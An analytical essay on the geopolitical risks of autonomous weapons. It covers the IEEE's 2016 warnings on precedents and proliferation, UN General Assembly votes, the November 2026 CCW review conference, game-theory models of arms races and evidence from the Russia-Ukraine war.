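# Geopolitical dangers of legitimizing autonomous weapons and of their spread

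## What the IEEE said about autonomous weapons in 2016

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Bode and Huelss, in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, treat this independence as a defining feature. With a remotely piloted weapon, by contrast, a human operator chooses the target from a distance, as the crews of most armed drones have done so far. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same distinction in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and added that antimissile systems are autonomous but not lethal, because they target missiles, not people. UN documents usually speak of "lethal autonomous weapons systems". SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, omits "lethal" because states and experts increasingly accept that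 a weapon need not be lethal to count as autonomous.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under human supervision. It adds that limits on where and against what they use them are loosening. Bode et al. (2023) note that loitering munitions, single-use flying weapons that circle an area until they find a target, may also count as autonomous weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus.

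Critics of autonomous weapons have long worried that acceptance by the leading military powers will draw other states in and make war more likely, and that the weapons will reach people who abuse them. Both concerns appear in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a draft that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) released for public comment on December 13, 2016.

### The draft and its terms

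The IEEE is the world's largest technical professional organization, with over 400,000 members when the draft came out. More than a hundred experts in eight committees wrote version 1. Each committee set out "issues", most with a short background and "candidate recommendations". Readers had until March 6, 2017 to comment.

The weapons committee had nine members. Its chair, Richard Mallah, also worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter by AI and robotics researchers on autonomous weapons in 2015. The other members included Russell, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Ryan Gariepy, whose robotics company Clearpath had taken a public stand against "killer robots" in 2014. At least some members therefore came to the work with a known position. The IEEE itself took no position. In the disclaimer to the next version, it attributed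 the recommendations to the committee members alone.

The committee complained that confused definitions were delaying international control, yet it never defined an autonomous weapon. It defined only autonomy, in a deliberately narrow sense, as the delegation of decisions to a machine. It gave the example of a chess program. Nobody has worked out the right move for every position in advance, and the program will often choose differently from a human. A weapon can have this autonomy in one function and lack it in another. For instance, it may search for targets alone while a person chooses which ones to attack. Even when an operator approves a shot, it is unclear whether the approval still holds if the weapon fires some minutes later, and whether it covers one shot or indefinite pursuit of that target.

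These questions bear on meaningful human control, the chapter's central standard. It requires that a person understand each attack and be able to decide on it and stop it, though its exact content remains in dispute. The committee interpreted the standard strictly in at least one passage, requiring a commander to be present and aware of circumstances on the ground as they unfold.

### The warning about precedents

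Legitimizing the development of AWS, the committee wrote, "sets precedents that are geopolitically dangerous in the medium-term". To legitimize a weapon is to treat its development or use as acceptable, by policy, law, purchase or unopposed practice. A precedent is an act that others later cite or copy as showing what is permitted or normal. The committee explained neither word. It went straight to four ways in which widespread adoption by major powers would destabilize international security:

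- A. A weapon may attack in response to a perceived threat. If the perception is wrong, a fight begins or grows that neither government chose.
- B. Some weapons will adapt their behavior so that an enemy cannot predict them. The same adaptation makes it harder for their own side to foresee what they will do.
- C. The strategic balance comes to rest on software. An upgrade or a successful hack can change what a force is capable of overnight, so no state can be sure for long where it stands.
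- D. Constant incursions, familiar from cyberwarfare, where attack is easier than defense, spread to the use of physical force.

The committee offered no cases or data for any of these dangers, and they depend on autonomy to different degrees. Hackers can also cripple a remotely piloted fleet, so the fragile balance is a problem of networked weapons in general. The fear of constant incursions depends on the premise that autonomous weapons favor the attacker, which the committee did not argue for. Elsewhere in the chapter, it listed the defensive weapons Iron Dome and Phalanx, which automatically intercept incoming missiles and shells, among the systems already in use. Mistaken attack is the danger that depends most on autonomy, since a remotely piloted weapon has an operator who can doubt the alarm.

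The committee next described a cycle in which states compete repeatedly for weapons, and each deployment gives rivals a reason to field something more sophisticated. Because speed wins engagements, this competition favors systems that decide faster, and those systems grow more complex and harder to inspect. People have less and less time to intervene and understand less of what they would be intervening in, until they no longer take part in the decision. If several sides had such weapons, commanders would have little or no chance to deliberate and calm a conflict down.

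The committee's gravest claim, which it inferred from this cycle, was that AWS separate the number of weapons in an attack from the number of people needed to manage them, and so open the way to "scalable weapons of mass destruction". The claim really follows from autonomy alone, not from the cycle, and would hold even if only one state had the weapons. A force can launch only as many piloted drones at once as it has pilots, but it can launch as many autonomous drones as it can buy. The need for willing people has also been a moral limit. As the committee pointed out, soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, and machines would let a government carry out such orders on a large scale without them.

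The committee ended its argument by warning of a danger in AI itself, alongside the arms race. Without safeguards, systems that pursue goals in competition with one another could produce "flash crash" scenarios. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell about 9 percent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. US regulators attributed the fall largely to one big automated sell order. High-frequency trading programs amplified its effect by rapidly reselling to one another while other buyers withdrew.

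The comparison holds for the mechanism. Each trading program did roughly what its owner wanted, and the damage came from their interaction, which no owner had tested or could have tested alone. Such testing is even harder for rival armies than for rival traders, because armies hide their systems from each other. Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) makes much the same point about weapons trained on classified data. In a separate issue on rapid escalation, the committee warned that opposing weapons could intensify a conflict faster than people on either side could understand, and suggested small magazines, caps on the number of platforms and "circuit breakers". The comparison is weaker here, because an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but no authority can do the same to two armies, and the destruction can't be reversed as a fall in prices can.

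As a remedy, the committee proposed that engineers design systems to require human involvement in target selection, attack and self-defense. It also said there must be meaningful human control over individual attacks. If a person must decide on every attack, the number of attacks again depends on the number of people, which makes mass destruction harder. A commander who approves a whole operation and then releases a thousand weapons would not meet this standard. The committee called it unethical to design or develop AWS that lack such control and that their makers expect to be used offensively or to kill people.

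In the heading, the committee blamed legitimizing autonomous weapons, but in the body it described the effects of widespread adoption and never showed how one leads to the other. Presumably, a government would openly accept the weapons, other governments would cite or copy it, and adoption would grow until it caused the four effects. That is plausible, and Bode et al. hold that without regulation the practice of states will continue to shape norms. But states may also adopt the weapons without anyone legitimizing them, because a rival has them or because the parts are cheap, and refusing to legitimize them would then change little. The committee gave no historical example of a weapon that spread because a leading power had made it respectable, and it did not say how long the "medium-term" was.

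### The warning about customers

The committee's second warning was that the variety of "direct and indirect customers" would lead to widespread proliferation and abuse of the weapons. It named states under different types of regime, as well as militias, rebel groups, individuals, and companies, including private military contractors. It did not explain "indirect", which presumably covers anyone who gets a weapon through resale, transfer, or theft.

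The IEEE expected the weapons to become commonplace, again because a few people can manage many of them, and also because of what it called disintermediation. In commerce, the term means cutting out the middleman. In an atrocity, the middlemen are the officers and soldiers whose consent the leader needs, so removing them leaves the decision to fewer people.

The committee lists political oppression, crimes against humanity, intimidation, assassination and terrorism as abuses. Its one worked example is a warlord who attacks an opposing tribe, choosing victims by the interests they declare on Facebook, their DNA, their mobile phones or their looks. A weapon can detect a phone or a face from some way off, but it cannot read DNA from the air, so the warlord would first need a list that matched genetic records to people he could find. The danger therefore lies partly in data that have nothing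 to do with weapons. The committee separately addresses covert use. States and armed groups are tempted to use force when no one can trace the weapon to them, so the committee wanted identifying marks on AWS, inside them and in their software.

To counter these dangers, the committee set three obligations. Makers of autonomous weapons must "know one's customer", a banking phrase for the duty to check who a client is, and must design the weapons to resist tampering for unintended uses. They must also consider a system's foreseeable uses and whether the risk of misuse is high. Researchers must consider or discuss the possible ethical consequences of their work and of publishing it.

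Under the duty to know one's customer, the committee also called for more work on technical barriers to proliferation. It gave "cryptographic chain authorization" as an example but did not explain the term, which probably refers to a weapon that works only when it receives a chain of valid digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that any device with the matching public key can check. A government might sign an authorization for a particular army unit, the unit's commander might sign one for an operator, and the operator might sign the order for a particular mission. The weapon would check every signature and would not work if one were missing or out of date. In principle, a militia that captured such weapons could not use them without the keys.

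A captor might replace the electronics that do the checking. The committee recognized this problem in its discussion of accountability, where it recommended tamper-proof storage for authorization signals and advised against putting the human-approval hardware in a separate part that someone could easily remove. Even perfect locks would not stop two of the users the committee identified. An oppressive government that buys the weapon lawfully receives the keys with it, and a group that builds its own from commercial parts will not install a lock. Keeping the weapon from the lawful buyer depends on the maker's willingness to refuse the sale. On this issue the committee addressed only makers and researchers and left out export controls, the rules that require government approval for such sales abroad.

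The advice on customers is also in tension with the rest of the chapter. The committee declared weapons beyond meaningful human control unethical and wanted them prohibited, yet it told makers how to sell and secure autonomous weapons responsibly. The two positions are compatible if the advice applies only to the weapons the committee still allowed, namely semi-autonomous weapons, in which a person controls the critical functions, and defensive weapons that target only materiel. But the committee did not limit the advice to those weapons, and the abuses it listed under the same heading nearly all involve attacks on people. A company could follow the three obligations, market an autonomous weapon as responsibly made and so help make it respectable, which the committee had warned against in its issue on precedents.

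### Later versions

The IEEE received over two hundred pages of comments on version 1 and, according to its *EADv2 Feedback* file, released version 2 in December 2017, again for public comment. Version 2 included the weapons chapter along with the other original sections. The IEEE's summary of version 2 listed seven concerns about these weapons, including human control, audit trails, predictability and operator training, but not precedents or proliferation. The omission is weak evidence of a change of mind, because the 2016 summary had reproduced every issue heading, while the 2017 one was a short list of design and training aims.

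The bigger change came in 2019, when the First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* appeared with eleven chapters, none of them on weapons. In the acknowledgements, the IEEE explained that it had left out the work of three committees, including the weapons committee, "for timing reasons", and that their chapters might appear later, once they had passed review. Committees were supposed to vote on which candidate recommendations would become full ones, but the First Edition contains neither candidate nor full recommendations on autonomous weapons. It does keep a general principle that creators of autonomous systems must guard against misuse.

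Work on the subject continued at the IEEE. An independent group produced a report on the challenges of autonomous weapons in 2021. IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a white paper on military uses of such systems, builds on that report and on *Ethically Aligned Design*. It is meant to help people who make decisions about military systems meet legal requirements and determine who is responsible at each stage of a system's life.

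## The positions on accepting these weapons, and the UN votes since 2023

One state's acceptance of an autonomous weapon can lead other states to adopt it in at least three ways, some of which diplomats can interrupt more easily than others.

### How a precedent forms

One way is through custom, the unwritten part of international law, which rests on what states generally do and accept as lawful. If a government uses a weapon openly and other governments keep quiet, its lawyers can later cite both the use and the silence as evidence that the law permits the weapon. Some governments already argue partly from practice. In November 2023, Russia's delegate told the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, that concrete examples had shown the value of such weapons for defense and against terrorists and mines. He added that the law did not need updating, according to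 the record of the *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023).

A government can also justify its own program by pointing to a rival, without making any legal claim. Iran's delegate argued along these lines in a 2025 debate on military AI, saying that all states have an "inalienable right" to emerging technologies and that a few countries must not monopolize them (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). At the 2023 meeting, Cuba defended its anti-personnel mines by citing more than sixty years of US hostility. Such arguments work equally well whether the rival's program is secret or openly accepted.

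Bode and Huelss argue that norms also arise more slowly, from what armed forces routinely do when they design, test and use weapons, often before diplomats have discussed the matter. Suppose that the operator of an air-defense system has a few seconds to veto the machine's choice of target. If armies come to treat this as normal, a few seconds to veto becomes what "human control" means in practice, and designers measure the next weapon against it. Because nobody announces the change, there is no occasion to object. Meaningful human control is especially vulnerable to this erosion because states have never agreed on what it means. The practice may not have settled yet. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but not yet on a wide scale.

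### The case for a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty want states to agree on a standard before the use of these weapons establishes one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked CCW members that November for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" and for action against "the use and spread of these merciless weapons". He favors the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC's version would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people. For all others, states would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use, and would require human supervision.

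Part of the case against accepting these weapons is moral. Egypt's delegate argued in 2023 that an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The committee also heard that an algorithm could never determine what is ethical, even if it could determine what is legal. This moral objection would apply even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

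The remaining argument is that negotiations are urgent. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in November 2026. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued that after a decade of discussion "nothing less than a time-bound negotiation mandate" would be enough (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). If Bode and Huelss are right, the urgency is justified, because each year of routine use makes a strict standard of human control look more like a departure from normal practice.

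Løvold cites a count of 130 countries in favor of a new treaty, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 midway through the November conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the opponents include several of the states most likely to build the weapons.

### The case that existing law is enough

Russia, the United States and Israel oppose binding new rules on autonomous weapons. They hold that international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought, already covers these weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon they use.

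The best argument on this side is that the weapons may spare civilians. Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that the weapons can outperform human operators "by reducing the likelihood of error". The United States was more specific in a 2018 working paper for the CCW, arguing that munitions can deactivate themselves if they miss their target, that sensors can make commanders more aware of nearby civilians, and that a machine under fire does not have to shoot back immediately in self-defense. Israel has also cited both humanitarian and military advantages at the CCW.

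Russia considers existing law complete and opposes any binding instrument or moratorium. It also rejects ethics or human rights as sufficient grounds for restricting a weapon. In 2023, the United States took a softer line, saying only that the time was "not right" to begin negotiating a treaty. With six allies, it had submitted draft articles to clarify how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. By 2026, both Russia and the United States preferred open-ended discussion and voluntary guidelines, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

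The United States had also promoted a voluntary alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. More than fifty governments have endorsed it. They pledge to review weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test the systems, and keep the ability to shut down any that behave in unintended ways. They do not promise that a person will decide on each attack, and no one can penalize them for breaking their pledges. Washington's rivals have not accepted the language of responsibility either. In 2025, Russia voted against a separate UN text on military AI partly because it considered "responsible use" an exclusively Western approach.

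The humanitarian argument is a reasonable objection to a total ban, which would also prohibit weapons that do less harm than the alternatives. It is a much weaker objection to the two-tier approach, under which states could keep and regulate such weapons. Russia did not identify the examples behind its claim about errors, and Løvold mentions reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The legal argument is also incomplete, because humanitarian law governs how armies fight. A state could obey it in every attack and still start an arms race, or sell its weapons to a government that will misuse them. Even if the law is adequate on the battlefield, that does not answer either of the IEEE committee's warnings.

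### The case against a pre-emptive ban

Others want regulation but think that a ban adopted before the weapons are widespread would backfire. A paper from Air University, the US Air Force's center for officer education, argues that such a ban would cause the unregulated spread its supporters want to prevent. Presumably, governments that take treaties seriously would stop developing the weapons, while others would carry on. The most careful developers would then have no say over testing, safeguards or terms of sale, and buyers would turn to suppliers who impose no such conditions. Inspectors could do little to stop this, because the software that makes a drone autonomous is easy to hide and much of the hardware has civilian uses.

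The opposition of Russia and the United States makes this more plausible, since a ban without them would mainly bind states that already favor one. But the argument assumes that a prohibition has no effect on governments outside it, and the record on landmines is mixed. India never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, yet its delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that India was observing a moratorium on exporting them and had stopped producing mines that detectors cannot find, as a CCW protocol requires. But the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* mentions reports in 2025 that several members intended to leave the mine treaty. So a ban can influence outsiders, but it can also lose members when they feel threatened.

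The objection also applies mainly to a complete ban, which most treaty supporters no longer propose. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed a draft that combined prohibitions with regulations. Under such rules, a careful developer could keep making many autonomous weapons and help set the standards for them.

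### The General Assembly's votes

General Assembly resolutions on this subject are recommendations and do not legally bind states, even those that vote for them. The votes do show how many governments hold a view, and the demands in the resolutions have grown each year.

| Text | What states asked for | For–against–abstaining | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, December 22, 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and others | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
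| Resolution 79/62, December 2, 2024 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Resolution 80/57, December 1, 2025 | Completion of the elements of an instrument in the CCW, "with a view to future negotiations" | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Draft resolution, October 29, 2026 (First Committee vote) | An advance to negotiations in the CCW | 163–5–9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

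The 2026 figures come from the First Committee, which votes on each draft before the full Assembly does, usually in December, so they should be compared with earlier committee votes. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* gives 164–5–8 for 2023, Human Rights Watch (2024) gives 161–3–13 for 2024, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives 156–5–8 for 2025. Support in committee rose by seven votes in 2026, almost regaining its 2023 level, although states were now asking for negotiations.

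Russia said it opposed the 2023 resolution mainly to protect the CCW. Its delegate said that the resolution would undermine the expert group in Geneva, where all the key states take part and decide by consensus, and that it focused one-sidedly on risks. Iran abstained, partly because the draft did not define the weapons and mentioned human rights. The choice of forum also matters to smaller states. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty, pointed out that many Caribbean and Pacific countries have no delegation in Geneva or do not belong to the CCW. The 2025 consultations in New York let them take part, though Russia complained that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions there.

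The most important change is in the US position. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, on the understanding that the CCW would remain the main forum, and did not oppose the 2024 one. It then voted against both later texts. The new references to negotiations partly explain this, because the United States had already said that it was too early to negotiate. But in December 2025 it also opposed the separate resolution on military AI, which planned only informal exchanges, so the change of administration in January 2025 probably mattered as well.

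In 2024, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained, and each either borders Russia or is close to the war. Their abstentions fit the pattern of states reluctant to give up a weapon that a rival may use, although they may have had other reasons. Of the six, only Poland abstained again in 2025. China abstained in both years.

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the text of resolution 80/57, raises both of the IEEE committee's worries. Its preamble lists an emerging arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, and proliferation "including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". The resolution does not attribute these risks to legitimizing the weapons, however, and "unauthorized recipients" leaves out repressive governments that buy them lawfully, which were among the customers the IEEE committee feared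 most. The operative paragraphs, which set out what states want done, propose no measure aimed specifically at arms races or transfers.

In the next paragraph of the preamble, the Assembly concedes that the other side's humanitarian argument deserves consideration. It recognizes that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". The sentence covers emerging technologies in general, so it does not endorse autonomous weapons.

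Even a non-binding resolution can affect how a precedent forms. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of what states accept as law. It also found that resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not establish a prohibition, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. Far fewer states oppose the resolutions on autonomous weapons, but the Assembly has not used them to declare the weapons unlawful, and the opponents include leading military powers. The votes do put objections on record, which makes it harder for a government to cite the silence of others as consent.

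### The CCW review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members were due to decide on the next step at a review conference in Geneva. In early September 2026, their expert group agreed on a text defining the weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states negotiate a new protocol to the convention. Under their plan, an expert group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

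The conference opened on November 16, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official whom Deen interviewed. Delegates spent the week in informal sessions. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but any one of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision.

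The most detailed account of the last night is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that favors a treaty, but news agencies confirm the outcome. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets, which mark disputed wording, around every operative part of the proposal to negotiate a protocol. On Friday and into the night, the pro-treaty states accepted one weaker version after another:

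- a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain
- an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"
- the same instrument without that presumption
- at about 2:00 a.m., a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions"

Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were out of the text by 3:30. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

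The consensus rule explains most of this. A state that wants no treaty loses little if a conference fails, while states that want one lose their chance to begin. The pro-treaty majority so had reason to accept almost any text that kept the talks going, and Russia had little reason to offer anything in return. This imbalance will recur because the agreed sentence itself requires consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the glass could look half empty. The Swiss president of the conference took it as proof that diplomacy can work in a divided world. That is true only in the sense that Russia and the United States remain in the talks and have accepted a date.

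Treaty supporters could also leave the CCW. In 2007 and 2008, governments frustrated with its slow progress on cluster munitions negotiated a ban elsewhere, in the Oslo process. Rauf expects a similar attempt on autonomous weapons only if the next two years produce little and the pro-treaty states are willing to move. Outside the CCW, they could restore the prohibitions that Russia had removed, because no opponent would have a veto. But Russia and the United States would probably stay out, and the treaty could then restrain them only indirectly, through other governments' reactions and its members' refusal to supply or help them.

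## Whether development by major powers leads to arms races and war

The IEEE committee expected that once major powers adopted autonomous weapons, their rivals would compete with them and peace would become less stable. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, other states feel less safe and arm too, even if none of them wants a war. The defense analyst Paul Scharre gives an example from World War I in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered more without either side gaining much.

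Arming is not always a mistake, however. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who pointed out that making a rival less secure can be useful, for instance if it deters an attack. Arming does harm when the rival responds in a way that leaves both sides worse off.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to develop autonomous weapons, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how much a state values each outcome under two assumptions, which game theorists call an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma.

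| The state's choice | Assurance game, rival refrains | Assurance game, rival develops | Prisoner's dilemma, rival refrains | Prisoner's dilemma, rival develops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Develop | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In the assurance game, both states like mutual restraint best, but a state that refrains alone does worst. Let p be one state's estimate of the probability that its rival will refrain. Refraining is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and developing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Refraining is the better choice only if p is above one half. At 60 percent, refraining is worth 2.8 and developing 2.6, while at 40 percent, refraining is worth 2.2 and developing 2.4. A precedent that lowered each side's estimate from 60 to 40 percent would therefore start a race that neither side wanted. The threshold is higher for states that would be in greater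 danger without the weapons. If refraining alone is worth 0 instead of 1, the threshold rises from one half to two thirds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if p is the probability that the rival refrains, refraining is worth 1 + 2p and developing 2 + 2p, so developing is always better by 1. Both states develop and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. Trust makes no difference, because even a state that is certain its rival will refrain does better by developing. A precedent that changes only what states expect of each other therefore has no effect. A penalty greater than 1 for developing would make refraining the better choice. International disapproval, which legitimizing the weapons would remove, might be such a penalty, but only if governments minded it that much.

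Which game is closer to reality depends mainly on how much a state gains by being the only one with the weapons. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, feared that it would gain a lot. He asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' fully automated forces made decisions faster than US forces, even if those decisions were bad. If faster decisions win battles even when they are worse, the prisoner's dilemma fits better, and the committee's worry about precedents matters less.

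If the assurance game fits better, states need ways to make their restraint believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this for AI far more powerful than today's. One way is to make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. But a promise shows only what the present government intends, and the next one may want something else. The reversal in US votes at the General Assembly after 2024 suggests that this problem applies to autonomous weapons too.

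### Whether the major powers are racing

In their 2015 open letter, AI researchers wrote that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. Scharre replied that there was no AI arms race. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more comparable rivals to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25. The naval race between Britain and Germany before World War I is a standard example. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and described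 an "adoption competition", won by the military that learns to use the technology best.

AI's small share of military spending shows that AI is not driving military budgets, but it does not show how fast spending on AI is growing, and Wallace's test is about growth. States can also race to build one kind of weapon while their total budgets grow slowly.

The official figures for 2025 and 2026 are mixed:

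- **United States.** In its request for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon gave autonomy a separate section for the first time, at $13.4 billion, or about 1.4 percent of the total. If this measured the same thing as the $5 billion in 2020, growth would have averaged about 18 percent a year before inflation, an arms-race rate. It does not, because the newer figure includes purchases and remotely operated aircraft. The request for national defense as a whole was about 13 percent higher than the year before, and in January 2026 President Trump called for $1.5 trillion for 2027, roughly half as much again.
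- **China.** The government announced a 7.2 percent increase in its defense budget for 2025, the same as in the two previous years, and about 7 percent for 2026. It does not publish a figure for autonomous weapons.
- **Russia.** Planned spending on national defense rose by about a quarter in 2025, to 13.5 trillion rubles, and the budget for 2026 was slightly lower.
- **Ukraine.** The defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small first-person-view drones in 2025, roughly three times as many as in 2024. Human pilots fly most drones of this type through a video link.

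The US and China do not meet Wallace's test, because only US spending is growing abnormally fast. Most of the money also has nothing to do with autonomy. Russia and Ukraine are certainly competing at an abnormal rate, but they were already at war, so their case cannot be evidence that arms races lead to war.

Officials' statements are better evidence of rivalry. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. Pete Hegseth, the current head of the Pentagon, said that military AI "is going to be a race", according to Lawfare. He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means a mismatch between what an AI system does and what people want it to do.

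Hegseth's statement supports another of Scharre's concerns, that belief in a race can be dangerous even if there isn't one, because armed forces may skip tests to save time. The US military did so with a simpler machine, the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Its development was behind schedule, and the military ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. In April 2000 this kind of airflow caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Skipping tests of an autonomous weapon could lead to deaths in another country and start a crisis.

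### Autonomy in the Russia-Ukraine war

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that wars outside direct great-power conflict speed up military AI competition. Armies at war improve their weapons under pressure that test ranges can't match. Allies share the lessons, and governments elsewhere see what works and spend to catch up. Their main case is Ukraine, where they report that the war has cut development cycles from years to months.

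Their examples show that parts of the process of finding and attacking targets are commonly autonomous, but the whole process much more rarely is. Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, carries an Nvidia computer that recognizes targets in the last phase of flight. Ukraine's Avengers software scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, but it does not attack them. Neither side had fielded fully autonomous swarms. The activists at the UN talks in 2026 similarly said that drones that strike independently were not yet in wide use. However, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that weapons in Ukraine had already attacked without a person directly involved in the decision. It also warns that governments and manufacturers are often vague about how autonomous their weapons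 are.

Much of the pressure toward autonomy in this war comes from jamming. When an enemy cuts the radio link, a remotely piloted drone is useless, but one that can recognize its target may still hit it. So an army has a reason to automate even if its enemy has no autonomous weapons and no other state has set an example. This situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma more than the assurance game.

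Kempkey and colleagues also describe cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build Iranian-designed Shahed drones in Russia. This is strong evidence that drone production is spreading, but weaker evidence that autonomous weapons are, since a Shahed can fly to coordinates entered in advance. Kempkey and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the current investment in autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular war.

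They also hold, much as Bode and Huelss do, that routine use makes a practice seem normal, and they apply this to smaller wars that no agreed rules cover. A country fighting for survival may therefore set the precedent, rather than a major power's policy, and other governments will find that harder to condemn.

### From arms races to war

Even a real arms race may not end in war. Britain and Germany fought in 1914, but the United States and the Soviet Union built enormous nuclear arsenals and never fought each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues cite research by Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011), who found that arms races are associated with a markedly higher probability of war when they occur within an existing rivalry, which is worrying for the United States and China. But this is a correlation, and states that expect to fight have good reason to arm first, so an arms race may be a result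 of the danger of war as well as a cause.

The risk of an arms race or war depends largely on whether the weapons favor attack or defense. If they favor attack, each side fears that waiting will let the other strike first. Weapons that favor defense let a state arm without threatening its neighbors much, which eases the security dilemma. The war in Ukraine offers some evidence that they favor defense, because cheap drones and constant surveillance there have led to very heavy losses in massed tank attacks.

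This defensive advantage may not last or apply everywhere. Most of those drones have pilots, which limits their numbers. Autonomous drones would not have that limit, so an attacker might send a swarm large enough to exhaust a defender's missiles. Either side could also still send long-range drones against cities, even if defenders have the advantage on the ground. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that smaller wars almost certainly speed up the development and spread of military AI, but that the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". They based both judgments on published research and historical cases and did not calculate probabilities.

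### Escalation at machine speed

Even without an arms race, autonomous weapons could also turn a crisis into a war by accident, as the IEEE committee warned. Scharre adds that if forces act faster than political leaders can decide, the leaders may struggle to end the fighting. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human decisions a battlefield "singularity".

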